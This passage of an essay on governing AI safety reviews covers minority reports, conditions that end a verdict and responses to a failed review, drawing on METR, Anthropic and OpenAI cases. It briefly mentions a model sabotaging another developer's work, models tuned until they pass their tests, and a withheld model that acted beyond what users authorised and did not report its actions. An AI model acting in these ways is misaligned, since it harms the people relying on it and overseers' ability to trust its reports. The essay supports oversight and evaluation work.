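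An evaluator can lose the argument over every finding and still disagree with the verdict. The rail assessor may accept that the case establishes T for daytime use but expect tired staff to leave the assistant on at 8 p.m. The general practitioner may think the panel is too strict and that the delay will lead to deaths. Each should be able to add a page in their own words to the document that contains the verdict.

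The majority should reply to each minority report in writing, and the medical director should say what she made of each one. She can disagree with the rail assessor, but she has to explain who will switch the assistant off. An evaluator who fears for her next contract can withhold her name, but her report should still be published, and nobody should soften it to make the panel look united. Scripps News reports that members of METR's team disagreed about its November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Readers who know this will treat the estimate with more care.

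### When the verdict lapses

A verdict applies to one version of a system in one setting. METR's May review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models but expressly excludes Mythos Preview. Anthropic's sabotage report lists the claims that must stay true for its assessment to apply to other models. METR thought the list should also include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's, and the model might have more chances to sabotage the developer's work.

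A list like this is better than "review after any major change", because nobody agrees on what is major. The hospital's list might be:

- The company changes the assistant's software or the model inside it.
- The hospital uses it at night, in another department or for children.
- The rota has fewer nurses than the one the panel saw.
- More than 5% of checks in any month are late.
- A patient with an emergency goes unattended.
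- A year has passed.

Each condition needs a named person who watches for it. The company will know about a software change before the hospital does, so the contract should require the company to notify the hospital. The change that repairs W is also a new release, which is why the log includes a request for an evaluator to try it.

The date is only a backstop. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. At that pace, an annual review would miss several models. Small changes also add up, so the facilitator should compare each release with the one the panel judged, not with the previous release.

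A new review can build on the last one, with the facilitator following the diagram upwards from whatever has changed. Having fewer staff on the rota affects S3, W and T but not the test report. If the company has retrained the assistant, the old test cases are no longer much use, because the company may have adjusted the assistant until it passed them. METR recommends that Anthropic set aside some of its alignment tests and never use them to improve a model. The hospital could likewise withhold a few hundred admissions records from the company.

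### What happens after a "no"

AI developers' rules for handling a failed review are clearest when they review themselves. OpenAI's November 2026 account describes three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to others. A model that fails the safety review required for the next stage stays at its current one. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders could approve or reject the group's recommendations, so leaders who wanted a release could overrule advice against it.

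In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause any activity that appears to have broken a critical security boundary unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A panel's open findings should likewise count against the assurance case until somebody closes them.

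In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Stating the reasons in public was good practice, because people can now ask whether later models have the same faults.

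A "no" from outsiders has less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months when METR delivered its verdict on the automated-research argument, and METR expected a revised report in response. In the autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. But the oversight is voluntary and the companies have considerable control over what the auditors can see, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Thezvi adds that none of the four outside assessments OpenAI agreed to in November covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, which somebody would need to check after a "no".

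At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that every developer be required to show adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. They left open who would enforce this and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). State attorneys general have already secured commitments from OpenAI about decisions such as how quickly to resume training after a partial repair, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company.

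The hospital is in a stronger position than METR because it can leave the assistant switched off. It should use that position to negotiate a contract that lets it withhold part of the price until an evaluator has closed every critical finding. This gives the company a reason to finish the repairs. The evaluator's fee should be the same whether or not she closes the findings.
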